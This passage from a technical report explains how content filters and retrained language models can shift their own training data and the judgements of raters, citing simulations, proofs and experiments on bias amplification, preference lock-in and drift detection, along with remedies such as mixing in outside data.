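| Training text | Starting point | First model | After three more generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-written | previous model | 56% | 60% |
| model-written | previous model | 56% | 71% |
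| human-written | original model | 56% | 61% |
| model-written | original model | 56% | 65% |

Bias grew most when each model inherited the previous one's weights as well as its text. The model-written text also became less coherent. In the first of the two loops with model-written text, its quality score fell from 2.54 to 2.25 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

The left-leaning group's share of the prompts falls on a fixed schedule, whatever the model writes, so the experiment builds in people's reaction instead of testing it. Most of the growth in bias seems to have come from training on model-written text, not from losing users. With Llama 2, an older model, right-leaning continuations rose from 58% to 74% when the left-leaning group shrank, to 75% when the groups stayed constant but the prompts were new, and to 71% when every generation used the same prompts.

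In the same study, the models got worse at maths overall across generations. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems also narrowed, which could be mistaken for progress.

Keeping all earlier data, including the original human text, slowed the growth in political bias in some tests but did not reverse it. Similarly, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Amplification* that GPT-2's output leaned further and further to the right even when they used methods that reduced model collapse. The growing bias and model collapse were associated with different groups of neurons, which suggests that they have different causes.

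Selection can also counter such a bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues had the model write at least four continuations for each prompt and preferred those that were fluent and close to what the human journalist had written. They also drew more text from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this reduced bias more than the four other methods they tried. The method needs human text for comparison, so every round brings in information from outside the loop.

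In another test, they selected for fluency alone. They used direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer the more fluent of two continuations. The share of right-leaning continuations fell from 63% to between 61% and 62%, and fluency improved. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it changes the training method as well as the selection, so selecting for fluency may not be why the share changed so little. Still, the result differs from that of the image experiment, where selecting for a classifier's confidence made the classes unequal. A filter shifts a trait it does not target only if its scores correlate with that trait, and fluency may have correlated only weakly with political leaning.

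## When the standard shifts with the content

The studies of repeated filtering mostly kept the standard fixed from round to round. But the raters whose approval a classifier predicts read the same filtered websites as everyone else, and many of them write with chatbots. If a filter removes friendly slang for long enough, readers may begin to find the slang strange, and the raters among them will teach the next classifier that it is. The raters' independent judgement, which is the stable signal in Hardt's theory, would then change too.

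The evidence on how accepted content changes later judgements comes from simulated agents, mathematical models and experiments with people. Nobody has traced such a change back to a real acceptability filter.

### Norms as habits of approval

Leibo and colleagues define norms through sanctions, which are words or actions that express approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if people across a society, including strangers, conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it mainly because others already do, such as saying "hello" when they answer the phone.

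The content of a norm can be arbitrary, because the same community could have settled on a different norm. Its members may still care a great deal which norm they have. They might all prefer another but keep the existing one because nobody can change it alone.

People learn norms from what others do and from what others punish, including punishments they only hear about. A filter can remove both kinds of evidence. When a newspaper blocks a threatening comment before publication, readers see neither the comment nor the replies that would have condemned it.

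### Agents that punish as they predict

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) simulates how a norm of this kind can emerge. The agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent can zap a nearby agent, which freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for a while. When an agent has the chance to zap another, zapping counts as disapproval and holding back counts as approval. All agents can learn from all of these events.

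In the researchers' Classifier Norm Model, each agent uses this public record to train its own classifier, which predicts from a single image whether the group would punish what the image shows. No behaviour is right or wrong in advance. An agent that zaps another gets a bonus if its classifier scores the situation at 0.5 or higher, and a penalty otherwise. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

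The way the classifier learns can turn a slight tendency into a rule. Each training batch contains 32 punished encounters and 1,024 unpunished ones, but training gives the two groups equal weight. A perfect classifier would therefore score a situation by *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is its share of the punished encounters and *q* its share of the unpunished ones. Suppose agents zap each other in 200 of 10,000 encounters, and grey agents are the targets in 40% of those encounters but only 20% of the rest. Grey agents then score 0.67. Others have zapped them in only about 4% of encounters, yet every agent now earns a bonus for doing so. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in early, mostly random punishment grow into a shared norm.

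They tested the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the rest get twice as much from green. Every agent would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, which makes those who don't help easy to recognise. In the second game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution.

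In 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half of the patches on average, and the agents collected more reward than ordinary learning agents. In 10 runs of Clean Up, they also coordinated better and collected more reward. The number of zaps, which the agents use to punish each other, stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement came from using zaps differently. The classifiers quickly became accurate, partly because the agents changed their behaviour to match the predictions.

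Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent likes best. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. Switching from blue to red would double the reward per berry eaten for half the agents and leave it unchanged for the others. But an agent that starts planting red on its own risks punishment, and red berries grow slowly when there are few of them.

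### Why the classifier had to stop learning

In these experiments, the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million time steps, while the agents kept learning how to act. They also ran Clean Up ten times without freezing the classifiers, and the group's total reward rose sharply and then quickly fell. They did not repeat this test in the berry game.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible causes but could not establish either. One is forgetting. Once agents stop doing something because others punish it, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop recognising it, so the behaviour can return. Censored feedback similarly deprives a moderation classifier of labels, though people may keep writing what a filter blocks.

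The other possible cause is random punishment. Learning agents sometimes zap others to see what happens. When nearly everybody cooperates, these zaps mostly hit cooperating agents, and the classifier may learn that cooperation deserves punishment. The scoring formula makes this plausible. If zaps hit at random, punished and unpunished encounters look alike, so *p* equals *q* and the score is 0.5, where the bonus begins.

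Freezing the classifiers kept the norms fairly stable, and the classifiers still predicted punishments well long afterwards. But freezing preserves bad norms as well as good ones, and groups settled on blue berries even with frozen classifiers. A newspaper that never retrained its classifier would avoid drift but keep any mistakes it started with.

The simulation shows that a classifier and the behaviour it judges can undermine each other, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is in moderation. Its agents receive an explicit bonus for punishing as the group does, whereas human raters may have weaker reasons to agree with others. The agents also benefited from seeing punishments publicly, but many moderation decisions are invisible to other users. When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they did better than ordinary agents but worse than they did with the full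 record.

### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues study a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and the users' preferences move towards what that model produces. A list of numbers φ(*x*) describes the features of an output *x*, such as how formal or humorous it is, and a list *w* of the same length describes what users like. The reward for *x* is the inner product of the two lists, which is high when they match. Each round has two updates:

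*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = (1 − η) × *p*ref(*x*) + η × *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*ₜ(*x*)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *b*) × *w*ₜ + *b* × (average features of the new model's output)

The first update gives the new model's distribution. A share η of its training data is curated output from the previous model, and the rest is reference data with distribution *p*ref. The factor *H*ₜ(*x*) is above 1 for outputs that users pick more often than average and below 1 for the others. In the second update, *b* (β in the paper) is the fraction of the way that preferences move towards the new output. The constant τ sets how strongly users' choices depend on the reward.

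Take a model that writes in two unrelated styles, A and B, with A making up 55% of its output. Users like both equally at first and choose from a large number of texts. With τ at 1 and *b* at 0.2, the equations give the following shares for style A:

| Training data | Preferences | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curated output only | fixed | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
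| curated output only | follow the model | 55% | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| curated output only | follow the model | 45% | 40% | 22% | 3% |
| half curated, half reference (50% A) | follow the model | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When users' preferences are fixed, A's small initial lead has no effect, because users have no reason to favour A. When their preferences shift towards what the model produces, users see slightly more of A, come to like it slightly better and choose it more often. Whichever style starts ahead wins, even if it is no better than the other.

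Reference data prevents this only if there is enough of it, and in the example the threshold is one-third of the training set. With only 20% reference data, A settles at about 81% if it starts ahead and 19% if it starts behind.

Wei and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general. With curated output alone, the loop can end at any single item, with the model producing only that item and users preferring it. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state wherever it starts. The first pattern has an exception when two items have identical features, because users' choices can't favour one over the other and any mixture of the two can persist.

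The proof of lock-in is much narrower than these summaries suggest, because it covers only items that already dominate. If the items have unrelated features, the winner must start with more than 87.5% of the output, and users must already strongly prefer it. The item with a small lead in the example also wins under the same equations, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The proof of a single end state requires η × (*L*ₚ + 2*L*𝓌) to be below 1, where

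*L*ₚ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and *L*𝓌 = 2τe^(4τ).

These constants limit how strongly one round of curation can respond to changes in the model and in the preferences. With τ at 1, the condition allows a curated share of less than 0.3%, although the example still has a single end state with a share of up to two-thirds. In the paper's experiments τ is 5, which would lower the limit to about one part in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

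### Aeroplanes, cats and sports news

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, a generator produced 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the generator trained on the result. When the users started with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. Cats became the dominant class when the users started with a preference for them instead. With 90% real images in the training data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

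A second type of image generator changed more slowly. In three separate runs, aeroplanes made up 58% to 59% of its images after ten rounds.

For text, the researchers used GPT-2 and news articles on four topics. After ten rounds of training only on selected output, more than 90% of the text was about sports if users initially preferred sports. Science and technology similarly came to dominate if users initially preferred that topic. Including real articles in the training text again reduced the effect, but GPT-2's output did not match the training mix well. Even when 90% of the training text was real news, divided equally among the four topics, only 12% of the output was world news.

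These experiments are better evidence about curation than about changing preferences. The simulated users started with a strong preference, and *b* was only 0.01, so about 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. Aeroplanes would presumably have taken over even with fixed preferences. Raising *b* to 0.3 delayed lock-in, because the users first got used to the varied images the model was still producing. No experiment started with neutral users and a small accidental lead, which is the case where changing preferences matter most.

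### Beliefs that count twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model that concerns beliefs instead of tastes. In it, people estimate a quantity from their own observations and also consult a language model, which learns from all their estimates. Each person treats the language model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so the same observations count more than once.

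The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the weight the model gives each person's estimate and by the weight each person gives the model's. A weight of 1 means counting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

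They also looked for this loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases variety increased over time. The drops fit the theory, but a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use the chatbot for different tasks.

### How exposure changes judgements

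*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a classifier can change people's own judgement. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants judged 53% to be so. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

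New participants then judged 300 sets, saw the network's answer after each of their own, and could change their minds. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing the network's answers, and by the last block of trials their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

Participants gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they weren't simply copying it. In Hardt's terms, the raters' independent judgement *f*\* had moved. This is worse for retraining than deference to a displayed score, because hiding the score would have restored the judgement of raters who had only deferred. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the shifted answers, so the experiment covers only one turn of the loop.

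The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias added, its answers had a 3% bias too, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. Acceptability labels are also noisy, since raters disagree about most comments, so a moderation classifier could exaggerate a small bias that raters share. However, the experiment used a task with correct answers, and people may hold their views about insults more firmly than their impressions of 12 faces seen for half a second.

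*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar lasting influence in a simulated medical task, where people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors when they later worked without it. The influence can also counter an existing bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women after reading short descriptions by ChatGPT. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions fitted gender stereotypes and less so when the descriptions contradicted them.

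### Writing with a language model

Language models can also change the text that people submit under their own names. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

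A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments on each. They had three language models revise the essays using the comments and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, a model changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

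Model-written judgements can shift the standard a classifier learns. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for a large 2026 machine-learning conference, 21% of which a language model had written or heavily edited. Those reviews gave scores a full point higher on average than the others, and focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. A classifier trained on them to predict which papers reviewers approve of would learn these criteria as the field's own. The comparison is observational, though, so differences between the papers or the reviewers could explain part of the gap.

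In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), language models wrote or improved paragraphs about people's political opinions. This made the writers' opinions look more polarised, especially when the model worked only from bullet points. Someone who reads many such paragraphs could misjudge what other people think, even if no writer has changed their mind.

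Writing with AI can also change writers' minds. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their own opinions on the topic. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Much of the writers' work was reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They did not notice the influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. Asking raters whether a model has influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

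It is less clear how long such changes last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In Wei and colleagues' equations, preferences stay shifted until new content moves them again. If people's views revert between rounds, less drift builds up, but daily chatbot users may have little time to recover.

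### When norms ought to change

A shift in the standard may be justified. Norms change through legal reform, social movements and the arrival of younger generations, and a classifier that ignored this would enforce outdated rules. Leibo and colleagues describe how people who dislike a norm may keep quiet until they notice that disapproval of breaking it is weakening, and then abandon it quickly. A rater may have good reasons to stop objecting to a reclaimed slur.

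Filters can also prevent a community from changing its norms. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. Suppose that 30% of a forum's comments use a word in a new, friendly sense, and that the filter passes 70% of those comments and 95% of the rest. Readers then see the new use in only 24% of comments. The 25% threshold may not apply here, because the experiment counted committed people rather than comments, but a filter could plausibly keep a new convention from spreading by reducing how often readers see it. A stable standard therefore doesn't prove that the filter had no effect on it.

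The first way to tell drift from a community's own change is to ask whether the standard would have moved the same way if the filter had let different content through. The filter is probably the reason if people turn against friendly slang only where a classifier has been removing it, but probably not if they turn against it everywhere.

But a change that depends on a filter can still be the community's own. Leibo and colleagues note that people may at first think a new law is misguided and later endorse it. Similarly, a forum could vote to ban personal insults, use a classifier to enforce the ban, and find after a year that its members dislike insults more than they used to. The members chose the rule, know it exists, and can repeal it, whereas nobody chooses the change when a standard drifts.

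Approval after the fact can't settle whether a filter's standard was right. In the model by Wei and colleagues, users end up preferring whichever style won, so they would approve of either outcome. On Wikipedia, some of the people who disagreed with the rules had left. The views people held before the filter arrived are better evidence, as are the views of people who have seen what it removes. If a forum's first classifier wrongly rejected friendly slang and the forum's members now dislike slang because they rarely see it, their ratings will be sincere, but retraining on them will repeat the original mistake.

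## How to tell whether a filter is changing its own data

Suppose friendly slang makes up 10% of the comments people submit to a newspaper's website in January, the newspaper's filter starts blocking slang in February, and by June the share of submissions has fallen to 6%. Some writers may have given up because their comments never appeared. But the slang may also have gone out of fashion, or the people who used it may have moved to another site. The classifier's accuracy on published comments could stay at 95% in all three cases, so the newspaper can't use that figure to tell whether its filter caused the drop.

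Concept drift is any change over time in the process that generates the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates drift with outside causes from drift that the model itself causes. Real data usually contain both, according to Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*. They write the distribution after each deployment as

(1 − *w*) × D(θ) + *w* × *P*,

where D(θ) responds to the deployed model, *P* changes for outside reasons, and *w* is the outside share. The newspaper sees only the mixture. If *w* is one half, slang could have fallen from 10% to 2% in the part that responds to the filter and stayed at 10% in the other part, or the reverse.

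Checking whether retraining settles also doesn't show whether the filter or outside events are changing the data. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining can settle with a more sensitive distribution map when outside events determine a larger share of the data, because less of the data reacts to the model. But outside events then move the stable model, and retraining has to keep following it. A classifier may therefore keep changing only because of outside events.

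Standard drift detectors have similar problems. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on simulated feedback. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up, missed the drift in every test because the feedback did not raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. ADWIN, which monitors the data instead of the errors, detected all but the weakest feedback when paired with a model that caused drift, but it can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with an outside cause.

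A filter can change what people write, how they judge the same text, or both. Researchers can test for changes in what people write by alternating what the filter blocks, and for changes in judgement by using stored scores and comparing successive models.

### Alternating what the filter blocks

Gower-Winter and colleagues presented a detector called CheckerBoard at the AAAI conference in 2025. It needs a stream of items with true labels and at least one numerical feature. The detector divides the feature's range into bands and gives every item in a band the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. After a fixed number of items, called a trial, it swaps the predictions between bands.

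For each trial, CheckerBoard compares the first 100 items with the last 100. It calculates how the density of each class changed where the predictions were right and where they were wrong, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ, giving a yes-or-no verdict for each class. An outside event can make some kind of item more common during one trial, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every time the predictions do.

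The newspaper could apply the same idea by blocking slang in some weeks and publishing it in others. If submissions of slang grow by 5% in the weeks when it publishes slang and shrink by 10% in the weeks when it doesn't, changing fashions are a poor explanation. The filter's effect over one week would be about 15 percentage points. (CheckerBoard itself detects an effect without estimating its size.)

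The researchers simulated 100,000 items in each of 50 runs. In a self-defeating loop, a certain prediction makes similar items rarer, as might happen when a filter blocks slang. In a self-fulfilling loop, it makes them more common. The table shows how often CheckerBoard reported feedback.

| Strength of feedback | Self-defeating loop | Only one of two classes reacts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% |
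| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Strong feedback was easy to detect, but nobody knows which of the tested strengths corresponds to a real comment section. The test also gave too many false alarms. At a 1% significance level, it reported feedback in 10% of the runs that had none, and in up to 20% of such runs in other experiments. At a rate of 10%, a newspaper that ran the test every month would get about one false alarm a year.

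Longer trials made weak feedback easier to detect, unless sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. Detection became harder when another classifier made some of the predictions. A classifier with a fixed threshold noticeably lowered the detection rate once it handled a quarter of the items, because it soon pushed the data into a stable state where little was left to detect. A newspaper that first runs such a test years after introducing its filter may therefore find nothing, even if the filter drove out the slang long ago.

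Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real datasets with known feedback, so they added simulated feedback to three existing ones. CheckerBoard detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in data on loans and drinking water. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Some harmful content is even rarer, such as the self-harm prompts in OpenAI's sample.

The method also requires deliberate mistakes. A full checkerboard would sometimes publish threats and block polite comments, so a newspaper could responsibly use it only for borderline content. The newspaper would also have to pay people to label the blocked comments, whereas those labels were already available in the simulation.

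### Learning from stored scores

If raters see the classifier's score while they label, the developer needs to know how much the score influences their labels. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose training a second model that predicts the label from both the text and the classifier's score. Before deploying a new classifier, the developer can then enter its scores into this second model to predict how the labels would change.

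Ordinary data is usually not enough to tell whether a filter is changing its own data, because a classifier always gives the same text the same score. In the earlier example, the comment about the city budget scored 0.74 and its labels averaged about 0.71. That average could come from raters who would say 0.40 on their own but give the score 90% of the weight, or from raters who ignore the score and think 0.71. More labels for the same comment and score would not separate the two explanations. The researchers describe three situations in which the score's influence becomes identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits the data.

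The newspaper could show a randomly chosen half of the raters a score of 0.64 for the budget comment and the other half 0.84. If their labels average 0.616 and 0.796, raising the score by 0.20 has raised the average label by 0.18, so β, the strength of the feedback, is 0.9. This changes only what the raters see, so no additional rude comments are published. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) used small random changes to predictions to detect feedback, and piloted the method on a predictive system in a live search engine. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also intervenes on the predictions, but assumes that predictions have the same effect on every kind of content. This would be wrong if raters deferred to the score more on slang than on plain insults.

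If raters see only a flag, the developer can compare the labels of items that score just above and just below the classifier's threshold, as in the studies of Facebook and Wikipedia. This measures the flag's effect on labels only near the threshold, unless the effect is the same for all content.

*Overparameterised predictions* come from a classifier that is more complex than the judgement it influences. Suppose raters' own disapproval rises in a straight line with the number of rude words, while the classifier's score rises along a curve. Any curve in the labels must then come from the score. This method needs no experiment, but its assumption is hard to defend for moderation, where people's judgement of a comment may well be more complex than the classifier.

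The researchers tested all three conditions with census data and simulated feedback. They trained the second model on 200,000 examples collected under one predictor and tested it under a very different one. When none of the conditions held, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse than a model that ignored predictions. When any one of them held, it did as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor. With this many examples, even a little random noise was enough.

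With smaller samples, errors grew as the new predictor differed more from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually. They also assume that predictions affect only the labels, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. These assumptions roughly fit raters who work alone, but not commenters, who change what they write and react to each other.

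These checks work only if the developer stored the original scores, which datasets rarely include.-Scoring the old texts again with the current classifier may give different results, because the classifier may have changed, as Perspective API has. If β is 0.9 and a new classifier scores a comment 0.1 lower, the average label falls by 0.09, and a developer without the old scores can't distinguish this from a change in the raters' own views.

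### How far a platform can move its participants

Performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define in *Performative Power*, measures how much a platform can change what people do. An investigator chooses a population, a set of actions the platform could take, and a measure of behaviour. For the newspaper, these could be its commenters, all thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and the number of slang comments each person submits per month. If *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now and *z*_f(*u*) what they would do under action *f*, the performative power is

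the largest value, over all actions *f*, of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*).

Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions at once, so the investigator has to compare groups. Suppose the current threshold is 0.8, and the newspaper randomly assigns half of its commenters to 0.7. If that half then submits an average of 1.6 slang comments a month and the other half 2.0, the newspaper's performative power is at least 0.4. The true value could be higher, because another threshold might have a larger effect. It could also be higher because some people may have written more slang and others less, and those changes cancel out in a comparison of averages but not in the definition of performative power.

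Hardt and colleagues show how to get such a lower bound without a new experiment when a platform arranges content in slots. An earlier study found that an advertisement in the first slot on a search page got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average. Since the search engine could swap the two for everyone, its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

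This step assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what others do. In comment sections it does. For example, Facebook's deletions reduced later comments by other people in the same thread. The newspaper could assign thresholds by article instead of by writer, which would keep most replies within one group, though people who comment under several articles would still be in both groups.

A developer can also use the result to judge how much the feedback matters for prediction. Hardt and colleagues prove that if performative power is low, ordinary training on existing data gives nearly the lowest performative risk possible. But several firms with little power individually can have much more if they act together. One newspaper may have little influence over how people write, since commenters can go to other sites, but it may have more if most of those sites use the same classifier. A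 low estimate for a single site could therefore understate the influence of a widely shared classifier.

### Comparing three successive models

A developer can make Hardt's two-step estimate without an experiment, using the penalty δ from training and the scores that three successive versions of a classifier give to the same comments. In Hardt's model, each change in the scores is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. The developer can therefore estimate β by dividing the second change by the first and multiplying the result by 1 + δ.

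With no penalty, the first three versions in the earlier example score the budget comment 0.740, 0.706 and 0.675. Before rounding, the changes are 0.0340 and 0.0306. The second is 0.9 times the first, so β is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 × 0.740 from 0.706 leaves 0.04, the contribution of the raters' own judgement. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.40, the score at which retraining would settle. The developer can calculate this score after two retrainings, while reaching it by repeated retraining would take more than 22 rounds.

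To calculate the ratio across many comments, the developer multiplies the two changes for each comment, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sum of the squared first changes. If raters defer more on some kinds of content, the developer can calculate a separate ratio for each kind.

The method fails if the environment changes between rounds. Suppose a political scandal makes raters stricter before the third version, and their own score for the budget comment rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The third version then scores the comment 0.685 instead of 0.675, and the formula gives a β of 0.61 and a final score of 0.65, when the correct values are 0.9 and 0.50. A new group of raters or a different kind of model would distort the estimate in the same way. A fourth version offers a partial check, because the ratio between successive changes in score should stay the same if nothing else has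 changed.

Small samples cause errors too. With 1,000 labels for each kind of comment, chance would typically move a score by about 0.015, nearly half as much as the first real change in the example. An error in the second version's score makes one change too large and the other too small. If all kinds of comments moved about as much as the budget comment, the average estimate of β would be about 0.75 instead of 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) gives confidence regions for the stable model that account for unfinished retraining, and tests them on synthetic data, partly synthetic education data and a system that routes requests between language models. Once retraining has settled, the scores no longer change, so the two-step estimate has no changes to divide, but showing raters random scores still works.

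### What to record

To use all four methods on its classifier, the newspaper would have to keep:

- every submitted comment, or a random sample that includes blocked ones, with the date and a code for the writer
- the exact score, the classifier's version, the threshold and the decision
- the probability of each decision or displayed score that involved chance
- every label, who gave it, and whether that person had seen a score or flag
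- the dates of changes to the rules, the website and the group of raters
- working copies of old classifiers, with their training penalties

Blocked comments can be abusive or private, so a small sample with restricted access may be better than a full archive. The sample has to be random, so appealed comments can't replace it.

A company that filters text to train a language model has less control, because it can't assign different filters to the people who write the web. It could still give different users models trained on differently filtered text, and compare what they go on to write. It would need to record:

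- the source and collection date of each document
- its score, the filter's version and the threshold, including for a random sample of deleted documents
- how much of each training set came from people, from the company's own models and from other models, as far as it knows
- which language model supplied the grades or examples for each quality filter
- which model each user had, and which later training data came from those users

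### What outsiders can measure

Researchers without a platform's cooperation can still run some experiments. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension called Powermeter that randomly rearranges search results on the user's screen. More than 80 participants made about 57,000 searches with it over five months. Moving Google's first result down by one position reduced its clicks by an average of 42%, and moving it down by two reduced them by more than half. When the researchers also added advertisements or shopping boxes above it, its clicks fell by 66%.

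A similar extension could keep volunteers from seeing some published comments and measure how this changes what they read and write. It couldn't show them comments that the newspaper had blocked, or reveal how the writers of those comments reacted.

Outsiders can also submit a fixed set of texts to a public classifier at intervals and record how the scores change. If they have three known versions and know the training penalty, they could attempt the two-step estimate, but companies often change more than the training data between versions. Outsiders can compare the text of public training collections such as C4 before and after filtering. They usually can't find out how many comments a site blocked, how the writers responded, or whether moderators saw a score before deciding. Wikipedia is an exception because its public history includes most of the edits that other editors have reverted.

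## Ways to damp the loop

If the newspaper's tests show that its filter is driving friendly slang out of the comments, the newspaper could switch the filter off, but readers would then see the threats too. Most proposed remedies keep the filter and weaken one link of the loop by changing what the next model trains on, which labels the classifier receives, what happens to text with a bad score, or who sets the standard. Nobody has tested any of them on a real filter over several generations of models, so the evidence consists of proofs, simulations and experiments on single links.

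### Mixing in data from outside the loop

Hardt calculates how quickly outside data corrects a language model. In each round, a share λ of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest from a fixed source. If the new model learns this mix exactly, its error, meaning the difference between its word probabilities and the source's, is λ times the previous model's error. After *t* rounds, the error is λ^*t* times its original size. If 70% of the text is model-written, 17% of the error remains after five rounds and 3% after ten.

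The share of outside text can even shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error still goes to zero, but if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size.

Correction takes much longer if the developer keeps all the old data, because the early models' output stays in the pool. Over *t* rounds, the error then falls only as *t*^(−*r*/(*r* + *g*)), where *r* and *g* are the amounts of outside and model-written text added each round. Suppose 30% of the additions come from outside and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions. After ten rounds, 53% of the error remains. Reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes about 3,000 rounds, compared with seven if the developer trains only on the latest mix. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out an advantage of keeping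 old data. In the experiment with logical expressions, a growing dataset lost variety more slowly than one in which new text replaced old.

Hardt's calculation also has no filter on the model's output. In the earlier example, a filter passed 80% of text in style B and 95% of the rest, and B never returned to its original 10%. How much fresh text a developer needs depends on how much of B they are willing to lose. If the fresh text skips the filter, the example gives these figures:

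| Fresh text in each round | Where style B settles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 5% |
| 37% | 8% |
| 57% | 9% |

Changing what the fresh text contains is often cheaper than collecting more of it. With 30% fresh text, B would stay at 10% if it made up 13.4% of the fresh text instead of 10%.

### Choosing the reference data

Wei and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. The developer names the kinds of content to protect, the minimum share of the model's output that each should have, and the cost of collecting one example of every kind. If the kinds don't overlap, each protected kind must make up at least

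minimum share / (1 − η)

of the reference data, where η is the share of curated model output in the training set. This covers the worst case, in which users select none of that kind from the model's output and the reference data has to supply all of it. For each of many values of η, the algorithm finds the cheapest reference data that meets the requirement. It then picks the η with the lowest total cost.

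The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per round and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes. Frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had a minimum share of 8%. Each image of these had an invented cost of 25 to 30, compared with 1 for an aeroplane or a car.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Share of each protected class after 20 rounds |
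|---|---|---|---|
| all ten classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| all ten classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The algorithm met every minimum for a third less than the equal mix that also met them. In its solution, the developer buys 400 images of each protected class (8% of 5,000) for 44,000 and adds 43 of the cheapest images.

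The paper proves its guarantee only for shares of model output far below the 67% in this test. The minimum doesn't depend on that proof here, because 400 of the 5,000 training images show frogs whatever the users select. But the model must reproduce its training mix, and GPT-2 did this badly in the same researchers' experiment with news articles.

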